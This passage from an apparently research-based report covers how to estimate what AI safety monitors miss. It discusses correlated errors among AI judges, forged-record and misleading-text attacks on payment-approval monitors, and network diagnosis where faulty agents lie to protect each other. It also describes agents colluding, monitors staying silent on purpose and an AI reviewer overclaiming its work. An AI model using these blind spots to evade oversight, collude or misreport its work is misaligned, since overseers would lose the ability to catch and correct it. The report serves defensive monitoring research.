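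After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about one in 142,000. After 24 hours it was one in 1.3 million. None of the inputs had crashed the program, and a first crash would count as a new path, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash it.

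Chao's formula was less stable in this experiment. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula estimated a total of about 6,370. After a day the estimate had dropped to about 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. One likely reason is that the formula assumes random sampling from a fixed population, whereas AFL chooses new inputs partly based on what earlier ones found. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to its monitors would violate the same assumption.

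Böhme stresses that the results hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. They also hold only for faults that the checking software can recognise, as he explains in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018). A data leak that doesn't crash the program could happen thousands of times without counting as a fault.

#### An upper bound for released software

Fuzzers don't use software the way people do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to defects found by people who test a product before release. If $s$ defects have each occurred once in $n$ encounters, the paper uses $s/n$ as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect.

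The argument compares two explanations for the $s$ defects that occurred once. Suppose their total probability is $Q$. If they are $s$ ordinary defects, the probability of seeing each of them once is proportional to at most $(Q/s)^s$. If they come from an endless supply of different rare defects, it is proportional to $Q^s$, which is larger. The best fit is therefore that all of them come from the endless supply, which has a total probability of $s/n$. But some of them are ordinary defects that happened to occur once, so $s/n$ is too high on average.

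The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, $s/n$ averaged 29% and the true value averaged 28%, but $s/n$ was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A company that wants a reliable bound from a single test has to add a margin for sampling error.

The encounters must also be independent draws from the way people will use the product. Ordinary bug reports don't qualify, because people tend to report a defect once however many users encounter it, which makes common defects look rare. Automatic crash records are better. The bound also applies only to the current version of the software. If a login fault stops 30% of users, nobody will find the defects behind the login page until the fault is fixed, and the count must then start again. An approval step that stops an agent early can hide later misbehaviour in the same way.

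#### Use on AI agents

A developer who checks a 95% bound every day and stops testing as soon as it looks good has many opportunities to stop on a result that looks good only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound that holds at every check simultaneously with the stated confidence, so developers can check as often as they like.

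An upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure was tested on samples from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge's descriptions of the failures in those sessions yielded 538 types. The true chance of a new type fell from about 15% to below 10% over the course of 3,000 sessions, and the bound stayed above it throughout in 97.3% of trials. However, any session that an AI model gave a high success score automatically counted as free of failures, so the "true" chance may have left out cases where an agent completed its task but quietly did something harmful on the way.

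Li and colleagues also tested a version in which an AI model labels every session and an independent check covers only some of them. To show that the chance of a new failure was below 10%, this version needed 896 reliable labels on average, but 8,943 sessions. The original needed 3,045 of each. The new version works only if every real failure has some chance of being independently checked. Otherwise, the AI model could miss one kind of failure every time, and it would be impossible to put a bound on the chance of a new failure.

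Because of the same condition, flagged cases alone are not enough. If the web shop's 200 incidents all came from its monitors, the 6% is the chance that the next *flagged* incident is of a new type. The shop can't use it to learn about incidents that the monitors never flag, however many flagged incidents it collects.

One way round this is to count situations instead of incidents. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing to the operating conditions of machine-learning systems, and can include conditions that appear too rarely in the data as well as those that never appear. The web shop could classify all logged activity by agent, tool and permission, then estimate how often a new combination appears. This doesn't require any monitor to recognise harm, but it measures how unfamiliar the activity is, not how dangerous it is.

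### Planted test cases

A company can measure a monitor's catch rate directly by planting test cases, but not from the monitor's flags alone. Suppose the web shop plants 50 sets of rigged tests and a monitor catches 40 of them. Its catch rate is about 80%, so if it has also flagged 60 real sets, there are probably about 75 real sets in total. With only 50 planted cases, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which puts the total between about 68 and 90.

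Where a test case enters the system determines how much of the system it tests. Putting a bad transcript directly in front of a monitor tests only whether the monitor recognises it. Deleting a dummy backup through the hosting company's web page tests the whole route from the action to the report, including whether the action is logged at all. If the deletion is not logged, this test would reveal the gap, while a monitor shown a transcript of the same deletion might still pass.

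Planted cases can also show when a monitor has read less than it appears to have. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI reviewer reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a codebase. This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the four planted defects. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 24 of 519 files and missed all three planted defects. Two of these were in records it never opened, so being better at recognising defects would not have helped it find them.

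The main weakness of planting cases is that they may be easier to catch than real ones. Dong cites one study in which AI reviewers almost always detected flaws that researchers had planted in statistical work, and another in which no model found more than 21.1% of serious errors in real scientific manuscripts. The tasks and models differed, so planting doesn't explain the whole difference. But the effect on an estimate could be very large. With 60 real flags, the estimate would be about 63 cases at a catch rate of 95%, and about 284 at 21.1%.

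Planted cases can also be too hard to catch if too many are in one place. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, caught 91% of security flaws in C code when each file had one, but only 39% when each had nine. A test that packs many cases into one transcript could make a monitor look worse than it is.

Items that are supposed to be clean need checking too. In Dong's study of scientific results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 such items, and 8 of those flags correctly identified mistakes in how the items had been made. Counting those 8 as false alarms would have understated the auditor's accuracy.

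The best planted cases are probably copies of real incidents, with the names and details changed, inserted at a realistic frequency. Even these cover only kinds of misbehaviour that somebody already knows about.

### Random review of unflagged activity

People can find unfamiliar misbehaviour by reading a random sample of what the monitors did not flag. If a fraction $p$ of unflagged sessions is bad, the chance of finding no bad session in $n$ independent reviews is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

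$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30.

| Reviews with no bad session | 95% upper bound | Bad sessions this allows among a million |
|---|---|---|
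| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Three hundred clean reviews are good evidence that misbehaviour is not widespread, but a large company could still have thousands of bad sessions. Anthropic's researchers read roughly 50 flagged trajectories a week. If reviewers read sessions at that rate for a year and found no bad ones, the upper bound on the rate of bad sessions would be about 0.12%.

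This method does not work for very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far clean tests should change the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate. 520 clean tests multiply the odds in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3. For a harm that would be catastrophic even once, it makes more sense to prevent the action than to show by sampling that it never happens.

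Reviewers can concentrate on risky activity and still estimate misbehaviour across all sessions, as long as every session has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If they read 10% of sessions that involve payments and 0.1% of the others, each bad session they find counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The estimated total is still correct on average, although one discovery in the second group changes it a lot.

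*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) used a random sample and a targeted search to estimate how many vulnerable add-on packages for AI agents its automatic screen had missed. Reviewers found a missed vulnerability in one of 200 packages sampled at random from the 15,320 that the screen had excluded. The 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable packages was 2.4%, or about 370 of those excluded. The study also searched all 15,320 with extra rules for variants that the screen was known to miss, and estimated that there were about 39. This estimate was much more precise but covered only the variants in the rules, whereas the random sample could have turned up any kind of vulnerability that the reviewers were able to recognise.

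Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only half of the bad sessions they read, the bound doubles to about $6/n$. They also need enough context, since reading single sessions would not reveal the web shop's split leak. A random sample of the logs can't contain the unlogged deletion. To find it, reviewers would have to start from an independent source, such as the hosting company's inventory, and check whether each change matches an authorised action.

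### Which gaps each method can reveal

| Method | Misbehaviour that monitors sometimes catch | Shared blind spot | Action missing from the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture and Chao | estimates how much they missed, often too low | no | no |
| Good–Turing on flagged incidents | estimates the chance of a new type | no | no |
| Planted test cases | measures the catch rate | yes, for kinds that somebody thinks to plant | yes, if somebody performs the action |
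| Random human review | estimates how much they missed | yes, if people recognise it | only with an independent source |

The methods are most useful when the results of one can be checked against another. In the example with 50 extra sets of rigged tests, capture–recapture estimates that the monitors missed 20 bad sessions, when they really missed 70. Suppose there are 10,000 unflagged sessions and people read a random 1,000 of them. If the estimate were right, they would find about 2 bad sessions. Because 70 were missed, they will find about 7. If only 20 had been missed, they would find 7 or more only about once in 400 times. The company would then know that its monitors share a blind spot, and would have several examples of it.

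If the 50 extra cases were instead deletions that left no log entry, the reviewers would find about 2 bad sessions, as the wrong estimate predicted. This match would make the estimate look correct, and only a planted deletion or a check against the hosting company's inventory would show that such deletions were being missed.

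## Do several AI monitors miss the same things?

A second monitor is useful only if it catches some of what the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss one harmful act in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were independent, and one in ten if they always missed the same acts. AI monitors fall somewhere between because they tend to make errors on the same cases. This tendency also makes capture–recapture estimates too low.

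### How correlation affects a pair of monitors

Suppose each of two monitors misses a fraction $m$ of harmful acts. Their error correlation $\rho$ compares how often both miss with how often they would do so by chance. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always miss the same acts:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss}) - m^2}{m(1-m)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

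The first term, $m^2$, is the rate under independence, and the second is what correlation adds.

| Error correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.80% |

Correlation multiplies the rate of joint misses by a larger factor when the monitors are more accurate. At $\rho = 0.5$, two monitors that each miss 10% fail together 5.5 times as often as independent ones would, and two that each miss 1% fail together about 50 times as often. If the first monitor misses an act, the second misses it too with probability $m + \rho(1-m)$. This is 55% in the first case and just over 50% in the second, so cutting both monitors' miss rates tenfold hardly improves the second one as a backup.

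The formula counts missing reports whatever their cause, so monitors that stay silent on purpose about the same acts also raise $\rho$.

### Two AI judges and a list of rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors missed the same actions. The test used 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, 560 of which the monitors should have blocked. Two judges built on Claude models each missed 10.5% of those 560. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation is about 0.43, so the first column of the table is a realistic example.

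Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. So the rules were a much better backup for that judge than the other judge was, despite being less accurate. Adding more rules cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

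The rules and the judges read the same text, so the benefit came from their different ways of deciding. But the rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they were not designed for, and at that rate they would let through about half of what the judges miss. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the monitors, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang found no sign of correlation between the rules and the judges, but had too little data to establish independence.

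Some of the correlation between the judges' errors may arise because some sessions are harder to judge than others. In the earlier example with 50 obvious and 50 subtle sessions, the monitors erred independently within each group, but their errors had a correlation of 0.64 across all 100. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the measure used. The cause doesn't change how many acts get through, but it affects the remedy. A different model might help if the judges share a quirk of training, but the monitors probably need better evidence if the transcript makes the harm hard to see.

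### Shared errors on other tasks

Most of the remaining evidence comes from tasks other than monitoring. It is less direct, but covers many more models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models mainly on multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement would be misleading here, since two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. They therefore measured

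$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much the two models' answers agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement they would have by chance, given their accuracy. By this measure, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This is a concern when a company uses one of its models to monitor another, as Anthropic does, because the monitor may share the agent's errors as well as those of other monitors.

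Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a larger sample. On one set of exam questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, against 33% by chance. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the figure was 42% against 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers, and the pattern also held when 20 models rated résumés. The 60% and 42% measure agreement only in cases where both models are wrong, so they aren't values of $\rho$. Two monitors that only label things "harmful" or "harmless" would always agree in such cases, because there is only one wrong answer to give.

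Judges that compare two responses and choose the better one also have only one way to be wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three recent models from different developers on this task: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (For two judges that each err 8% of the time, the formula gives 7.4.)

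A common way to express such results is the effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, then their average vote is as noisy as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' ten smaller open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Nine judges from seven model families were worth only 2.2 in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where the correlation was 0.39. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

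The nine judges in Kohli's study had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. However, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

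The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are the least informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Because the outcome is the same for all three models, their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were independent. If half of the events happen and two people guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The models did better than guessing, so some of their agreement may well be real, but a value in the reported range, such as 0.77, is not a reliable estimate of $\rho$ for a pair of monitors.

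### A leak that a short program could catch

Models can also miss the same easy cases. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to monitor an assistant that looks up customers' personal data. The monitor reads one exchange and decides whether the assistant has given out another customer's data.

Xu varied how visible the leak was. If the assistant states a plausible address that belongs to somebody else, the exchange looks exactly as it would if the address were correct. This is a coverage gap, and no monitor can do better than chance. In general, if $\text{TV}$ measures how far apart the harmful and harmless exchanges are (0 if they look identical, 1 if they never look the same), then the best possible accuracy is

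$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{TV}.$$

Accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of harmless exchanges approved, so guessing scores 50%.

At the other extreme, the assistant gives the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group when the customer asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program that checks whether the value suits the question scored 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

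The models could recognise these leaks when told what to look for. Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind, and the average score for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A better instruction can therefore fix much of a blind spot without adding a monitor. The task was artificial and the models are no longer recent, so the exact scores may not carry over. The average also doesn't show that every model missed the same leaks, since some gave nearly the same verdict whatever they read.

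A second case shows shared failure more clearly. Two leading models each checked an earlier version of Xu's test and certified that all 40 kinds of data were free of clues. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be put in order, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the exchange. A simple statistical test exposed this pattern, which both models had missed, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

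### Sets of monitors that fail together

Correlations between pairs of monitors don't determine how often three or more will all miss the same act. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful acts, and the misses of each pair have a correlation of 0.5. All three could miss the same acts anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of the time, depending on how much the acts missed by each pair overlap.

The average correlation between judges' votes can fall while the panel becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues relabelled some of their test cases to simulate a subgroup of judges that fail together. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

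It is more informative to list the sets of monitors that can fail at the same time. Researchers in distributed computing, who study how to run reliable services on computers that may break down, have used such lists since the 1990s. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applied the idea to AI systems that check payments.

In this study, an agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice and attaches a short justification. Twelve monitors check the payment, one for each pairing of four small models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral) with three sources. A source is an independent record that a monitor checks an action against. The sources here are the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's own web portal. Each monitor reads the proposed payment, the justification and one source.

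Zanolini attacked these monitors with forged records and misleading text, repeating each attack on many payments. The monitors that an attack misled at least half of the time form a set that fails together. An approval rule is safe if it never lets a fraudulent payment through, and live if it never blocks a correct one.

#### Fraud and blocking produce different sets

Zanolini's pilot study listed all the sets together. Two of them covered all twelve monitors, so under the classical theory no rule can be both safe and live. But the sets were of two quite different kinds.

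Each attack that led monitors to approve a fraud worked through one source (the invoice, the accounting record or the portal) and misled only the monitors that read it. For each source, the largest group misled together was all four of its readers. Attacks that led monitors to block a correct payment usually worked through the justification, which all twelve monitors read. The largest groups that wrongly blocked a payment had eight to ten monitors and included readers of all three sources.

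Counting votes works badly against this combination. One forged source can produce four approvals, so the threshold must be at least five to stop the fraud. But the blocking attacks could leave only two to four monitors approving a correct payment, so this threshold would block it.

Zanolini instead proposes approving a payment when the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources between them. Two approvals are then enough if one monitor read the invoice and the other read the portal, but four are not enough if all four monitors read only the same forged invoice.

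The main study tested this rule on new payments and new attacks, using hypotheses and pass marks that Zanolini had fixed in advance. The first column of results covers attacks that were not used to tune the rules. The second column covers the most damaging attack against each rule, as chosen by a simulated attacker.

| Rule for approving a payment | Correct payments blocked | Blocked under the most damaging attack |
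|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.9% | 10% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% | 60% |
| Majority of the twelve | 57.1% | 100% |

The two-source rule and the best weighted vote were equally safe, each approving about 0.1% of frauds. The advantage was smaller when Zanolini tuned the rules without one model's attacks and then tested them on those attacks. It fell below the planned margin of 5 percentage points in three of four such tests but never disappeared.

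In the rare cases where fraud got through, one monitor that didn't rely on the forged source had also approved the payment by mistake. A stricter version of the rule stopped these frauds but also blocked 13.2% of correct payments. That might be worthwhile for large payments, particularly if a person reviews the blocked ones.

#### The worst-case test failed

The two-source rule can work against every attack on the list only if no fraud attack and blocking attack together mislead every monitor. If $M$ is the set of all monitors, $A$ a set that an attack can lead to approve a fraud, and $R$ a set that an attack can lead to block a correct payment, the condition is

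$$A \cup R \neq M \quad\text{for every } A \text{ and } R.$$

Suppose a blocking attack misleads every monitor except those that read the invoice, so only those monitors approve a correct payment. If somebody instead forges an invoice, again only those monitors approve. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any rule that approves the correct payment based on them also approves the fraudulent one. The two attacks don't have to occur together. This closely resembles the definition of a coverage gap, except that here the monitors' combined verdicts look the same in the harmful and harmless cases.

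One attack in the main study did this, misleading ten of the twelve monitors at least half the time. The remaining two both read the invoice. The planned worst-case test therefore failed, and no rule over those twelve monitors is both safe and live against every attack Zanolini measured. The two-source rule still did fairly well in practice, probably because the attack misled most of the ten only about 50–65% of the time, so a monitor with a second source often approved.

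Adding a rule engine solved the problem for the measured attacks. The engine is an ordinary program that compares the payment with the accounting record, so persuasive text can't mislead it, though a forged record can. Under the attack that had broken the condition, the engine now approved along with the two invoice readers, so the approvals came from two sources. Across all the attacks, the two-source rule with the engine blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

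One engine would not be enough against somebody who could forge its record and mislead every model at once. Guaranteeing protection against one forged record requires three engines that use three independent records. Zanolini concedes that with those three engines, this task would need no AI monitors. AI monitors are useful where the evidence is an e-mail or a contract that a simple program can't interpret, or where a payment matches every record but is still a duplicate.

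### More monitors or more evidence

Suppose the record of a harmful act is false 1% of the time, and a false record misleads every monitor that relies on it. When the record is true, each monitor misses the harm 10% of the time, independently of the others. Any one monitor can stop the act, so it goes ahead only if they all miss it.

| Monitors | All read the same record | Each reads a separate, independent record |
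|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% missed | 10.9% missed |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.002% |

With a shared record, the miss rate cannot fall below 1%, no matter how many monitors the company adds or how good they are. The example's assumption that monitors misjudge independently is also generous, given the correlations above. A second monitor of the same record may still be worthwhile because it removes most of the 10%, but monitors beyond the third add almost nothing.

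The records have to actually be independent. If a web shop employee copies account numbers from invoices into the accounting system, one forged invoice can corrupt both records, so the two-source rule should count them as one source.

Running a request again can also provide evidence. In Xu's hardest cases, a single exchange contained no sign of the leak. When the monitors were given a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs, their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 90.0%. When they only imagined the second run, accuracy was 50.4%, so more reasoning about the same transcript could not make up for the missing evidence.

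Monitors still missed leaks when given new evidence. When they compared two runs only on the item the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of harmless exchanges, because two runs often differ in wording.

More sources also mean more chances of a false objection. If every monitor must approve, one corrupted record is enough to block a correct payment. With GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as monitors, that rule blocked 31% of the correct payments in Zanolini's attack tests, while the two-source rule blocked none.

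Showing the monitors less information sometimes helps. When Zanolini hid the agent's justification, blocking errors fell to within 5 percentage points of their rate without an attack. The justification came from the agent under examination, so it provided no independent evidence, and an attacker could use it to influence all the monitors.

### Are monitors from different developers different enough?

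Using models from several developers is an easy way to vary a panel, but the evidence so far suggests that the benefit is small. It would help more if models from different developers missed different things.

Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. In Kim and colleagues' larger exam set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, a small difference compared with the 42% average. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that groups of monitors with different training origins caught no more than groups of equally skilled monitors with a shared origin. Even using a different type of model may not be enough to avoid shared errors, since *Decision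 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for judging.

Yang's results are more mixed. Three Claude judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. A fourth judge, GPT-5.5, stopped 13 of these, and the fixed rules stopped 28. But GPT-5.5 often referred an action to a human instead of blocking it. If a referral counts as a catch, the Claude judges missed 26, of which GPT-5.5 caught 21 and the rules 22. A monitor from another developer can therefore be nearly as valuable as a different method, if someone acts on its referrals. A DeepSeek judge that Yang tested separately was not clearly a better partner than another Claude model.

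Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation more than mixing developers does. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the average correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the GPT, Claude and Grok judges reached 93.3% without the small judges. A weak judge can differ mainly by making mistakes that a strong one would not, and such differences add little.

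Zanolini's tests of leading models give the clearest evidence that a monitor's developer may matter less than the source it relies on. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each gave 1,020 verdicts on attacked and ordinary payments, and all three were right or wrong on the same cases, with one exception. They erred when their own source was false. No model can detect a perfectly forged invoice from the invoice alone, so adding a model from a fourth developer would not have helped, but checking the invoice against a second record would have.

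The models differed more in how they responded to misleading text and signs of tampering. Of 38 attacks meant to block correct payments, all misled Ministral on at least half of its verdicts, while 17 did the same to Qwen, 9 to Llama and none to Gemma. Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained what looked like a trace of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected none. Using models from several developers is therefore a reasonable precaution against an attack that works on one model, even if it does little about ordinary errors.

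A company can measure all of this for its own monitors with planted test cases. If two monitors each miss 10% of 200 planted cases, about 2 cases should get past both if their errors are independent, and about 11 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Some of the cases should involve false records and misleading text, because errors on ordinary payments did not predict which of Zanolini's monitors would fail together under attack. A shared source predicted these joint failures well, but a shared model hardly predicted them at all.

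## How can a network identify its faulty members when some of them lie?

An agent that misbehaves in its own work may also give false verdicts on other agents. It can vouch for an accomplice, or accuse an agent that did nothing wrong. The web shop's owner then has to work out which agents to believe when their reports contradict one another. Engineers took up this problem in the 1960s, when they expected computers to consist of many chips that could test one another.

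### Five agents, two of them lying

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) set out the model that became standard after its journal publication in 1967. Each unit is either sound or faulty, and at most $t$ units are faulty. A sound unit always gives the right verdict on the units it tests, while a faulty one may give any verdict. Someone outside the network collects the verdicts and tries to name every faulty unit.

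Preparata and colleagues proved that a network can identify up to $t$ faulty units from a single round of tests only if it has at least $2t+1$ units and at least $t$ others test each unit.

Suppose at most two of the web shop's five agents are faulty. The owner arranges them in a ring and has each agent test the next two, which takes 10 of the 20 possible tests. A and B are faulty and try to protect each other. A vouches for B. B can't vouch for A because it doesn't test A, so it accuses D to discredit D's accusation against A. Both also accuse C.

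| Tester | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| A (faulty) | B is sound, C is faulty |
| B (faulty) | C is faulty, D is faulty |
| C | D is sound, E is sound |
| D | E is sound, A is faulty |
| E | A is faulty, B is faulty |

Counting accusations doesn't identify the faulty agents, because A and C have two each. But whenever one agent accuses another, at least one of the two must be faulty. If A were sound, D and E would be faulty for accusing it, and C would be faulty because A accuses it. If B were sound, E would be faulty for accusing it, and C and D would be faulty because B accuses them. Either way, three agents would be faulty, but the limit is two. A and B are therefore faulty, and the other three are sound.

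This conclusion depends on the limit on how many agents can be faulty. If three could be faulty, the same ten verdicts would also be consistent with A and B being honest and C, D and E lying.

If two of four agents are faulty, the owner may be unable to identify them even when every agent tests every other. Suppose A and B vouch for each other and accuse C and D, while C and D vouch for each other and accuse A and B. The twelve verdicts would be the same whichever pair was lying. The same problem can arise in any network where half the members may be faulty, which is why a majority must be sound.

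### Why two agents should not test each other

*Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) showed that the two requirements are also sufficient if no two units test each other. This follows from a short counting argument.

Verdicts can distinguish two hypotheses about which agents are faulty if one agent, sound under both hypotheses, tests another that is faulty under only one. The tester reports accurately, so its verdict depends on which hypothesis is true. Without such a test, both hypotheses may fit the same verdicts, because a faulty tester can give any verdict.

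Let $d$ be the number of disputed agents, which are faulty in exactly one of the stories, and $c$ the number that are faulty in both. Each story has at most $t$ faulty agents, so $d + 2c \le 2t$. If the verdicts can't separate the stories, only these $d + c$ agents test the disputed ones. Without mutual tests, there are at most $d(d-1)/2$ tests among the disputed agents themselves, and the other $c$ agents add at most $cd$. The average disputed agent therefore has at most

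$$\frac{d-1}{2} + c \;<\; \frac{d}{2} + c \;\le\; t$$

testers. But every agent has at least $t$, so this is impossible, and the verdicts always separate the stories.

This argument fails when agents test each other, because mutual testing allows twice as many tests among the disputed agents. Suppose A and B test each other and C is the only other agent that tests them, so each has the two testers that the bound requires. If C is faulty and A and B accuse each other, the owner can't tell which of them is the second faulty agent, and adding sound agents elsewhere in the network doesn't help.

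If each agent in a ring tests the next $t$ agents, no two agents test each other as long as there are at least $2t+1$ agents. In a network of 101 agents with at most five faulty ones, this takes 505 of the 10,100 possible tests, or 5%. So under these assumptions, not every agent needs to watch every other, and no two need to watch each other, unlike the guarded guards in the art gallery. Two agents then can't simply agree not to report each other, but longer loops remain, as in the web shop's ring, where A tests B, B tests D, and D tests A.

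### Using fewer tests

The owner can save more tests by using earlier results to choose each new one. *A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis* (Duarte, Ziwich and Albini, 2011) describes a method that looks for one sound unit and then has it test all the others. For $n$ units this takes at most $(n-1) + t(t+1)$ tests, or 130 in the network of 101. The final diagnosis then depends on a single tester, which is fine if sound testers are never wrong.

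Another option is to find one faulty unit, replace it and test again. In the web shop's original arrangement, each agent reads one other agent's command log. Suppose D vouches for E, E vouches for A, and A accuses B. If B were sound, A would be faulty for accusing it, E for vouching for A, and D for vouching for E. That would make three faulty agents, one more than the assumed limit, so B must be faulty. If B also accuses C, and C vouches for D, C may be faulty too, or B may have accused it falsely. The owner can replace B and repeat the tests to find out.

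For 14 units with up to six faulty, Preparata and colleagues' design for this kind of repeated diagnosis uses 24 tests per round, while identifying every faulty unit at once takes at least 84. But some faulty agents keep working while diagnosis continues.

If a few wrong classifications are acceptable, the number of testers required falls much further. Under the 1967 bounds, a network of 1,001 members with up to 500 liars needs 500 testers for each member. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, proved that if a majority are truthful, a fixed number of testers per member is enough to classify almost everyone correctly, however large the network. Liars can surround a few honest members and report them as faulty, but they can't do this to most of the network if the tests are well spread, which requires that no large group be nearly cut off from the rest.

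*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) points out that the fixed number still has to be large enough. The liars in this model may coordinate freely, but they cannot control the agency that collects the reports, which is outside the network. Other versions have no central collector. In one, described by Thulasiraman and Su in *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, each unit accepts reports only from neighbours it has tested and found sound. Reports then travel along chains of sound units, but each unit needs $t+1$ testers instead of $t$.

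### When sound testers make mistakes

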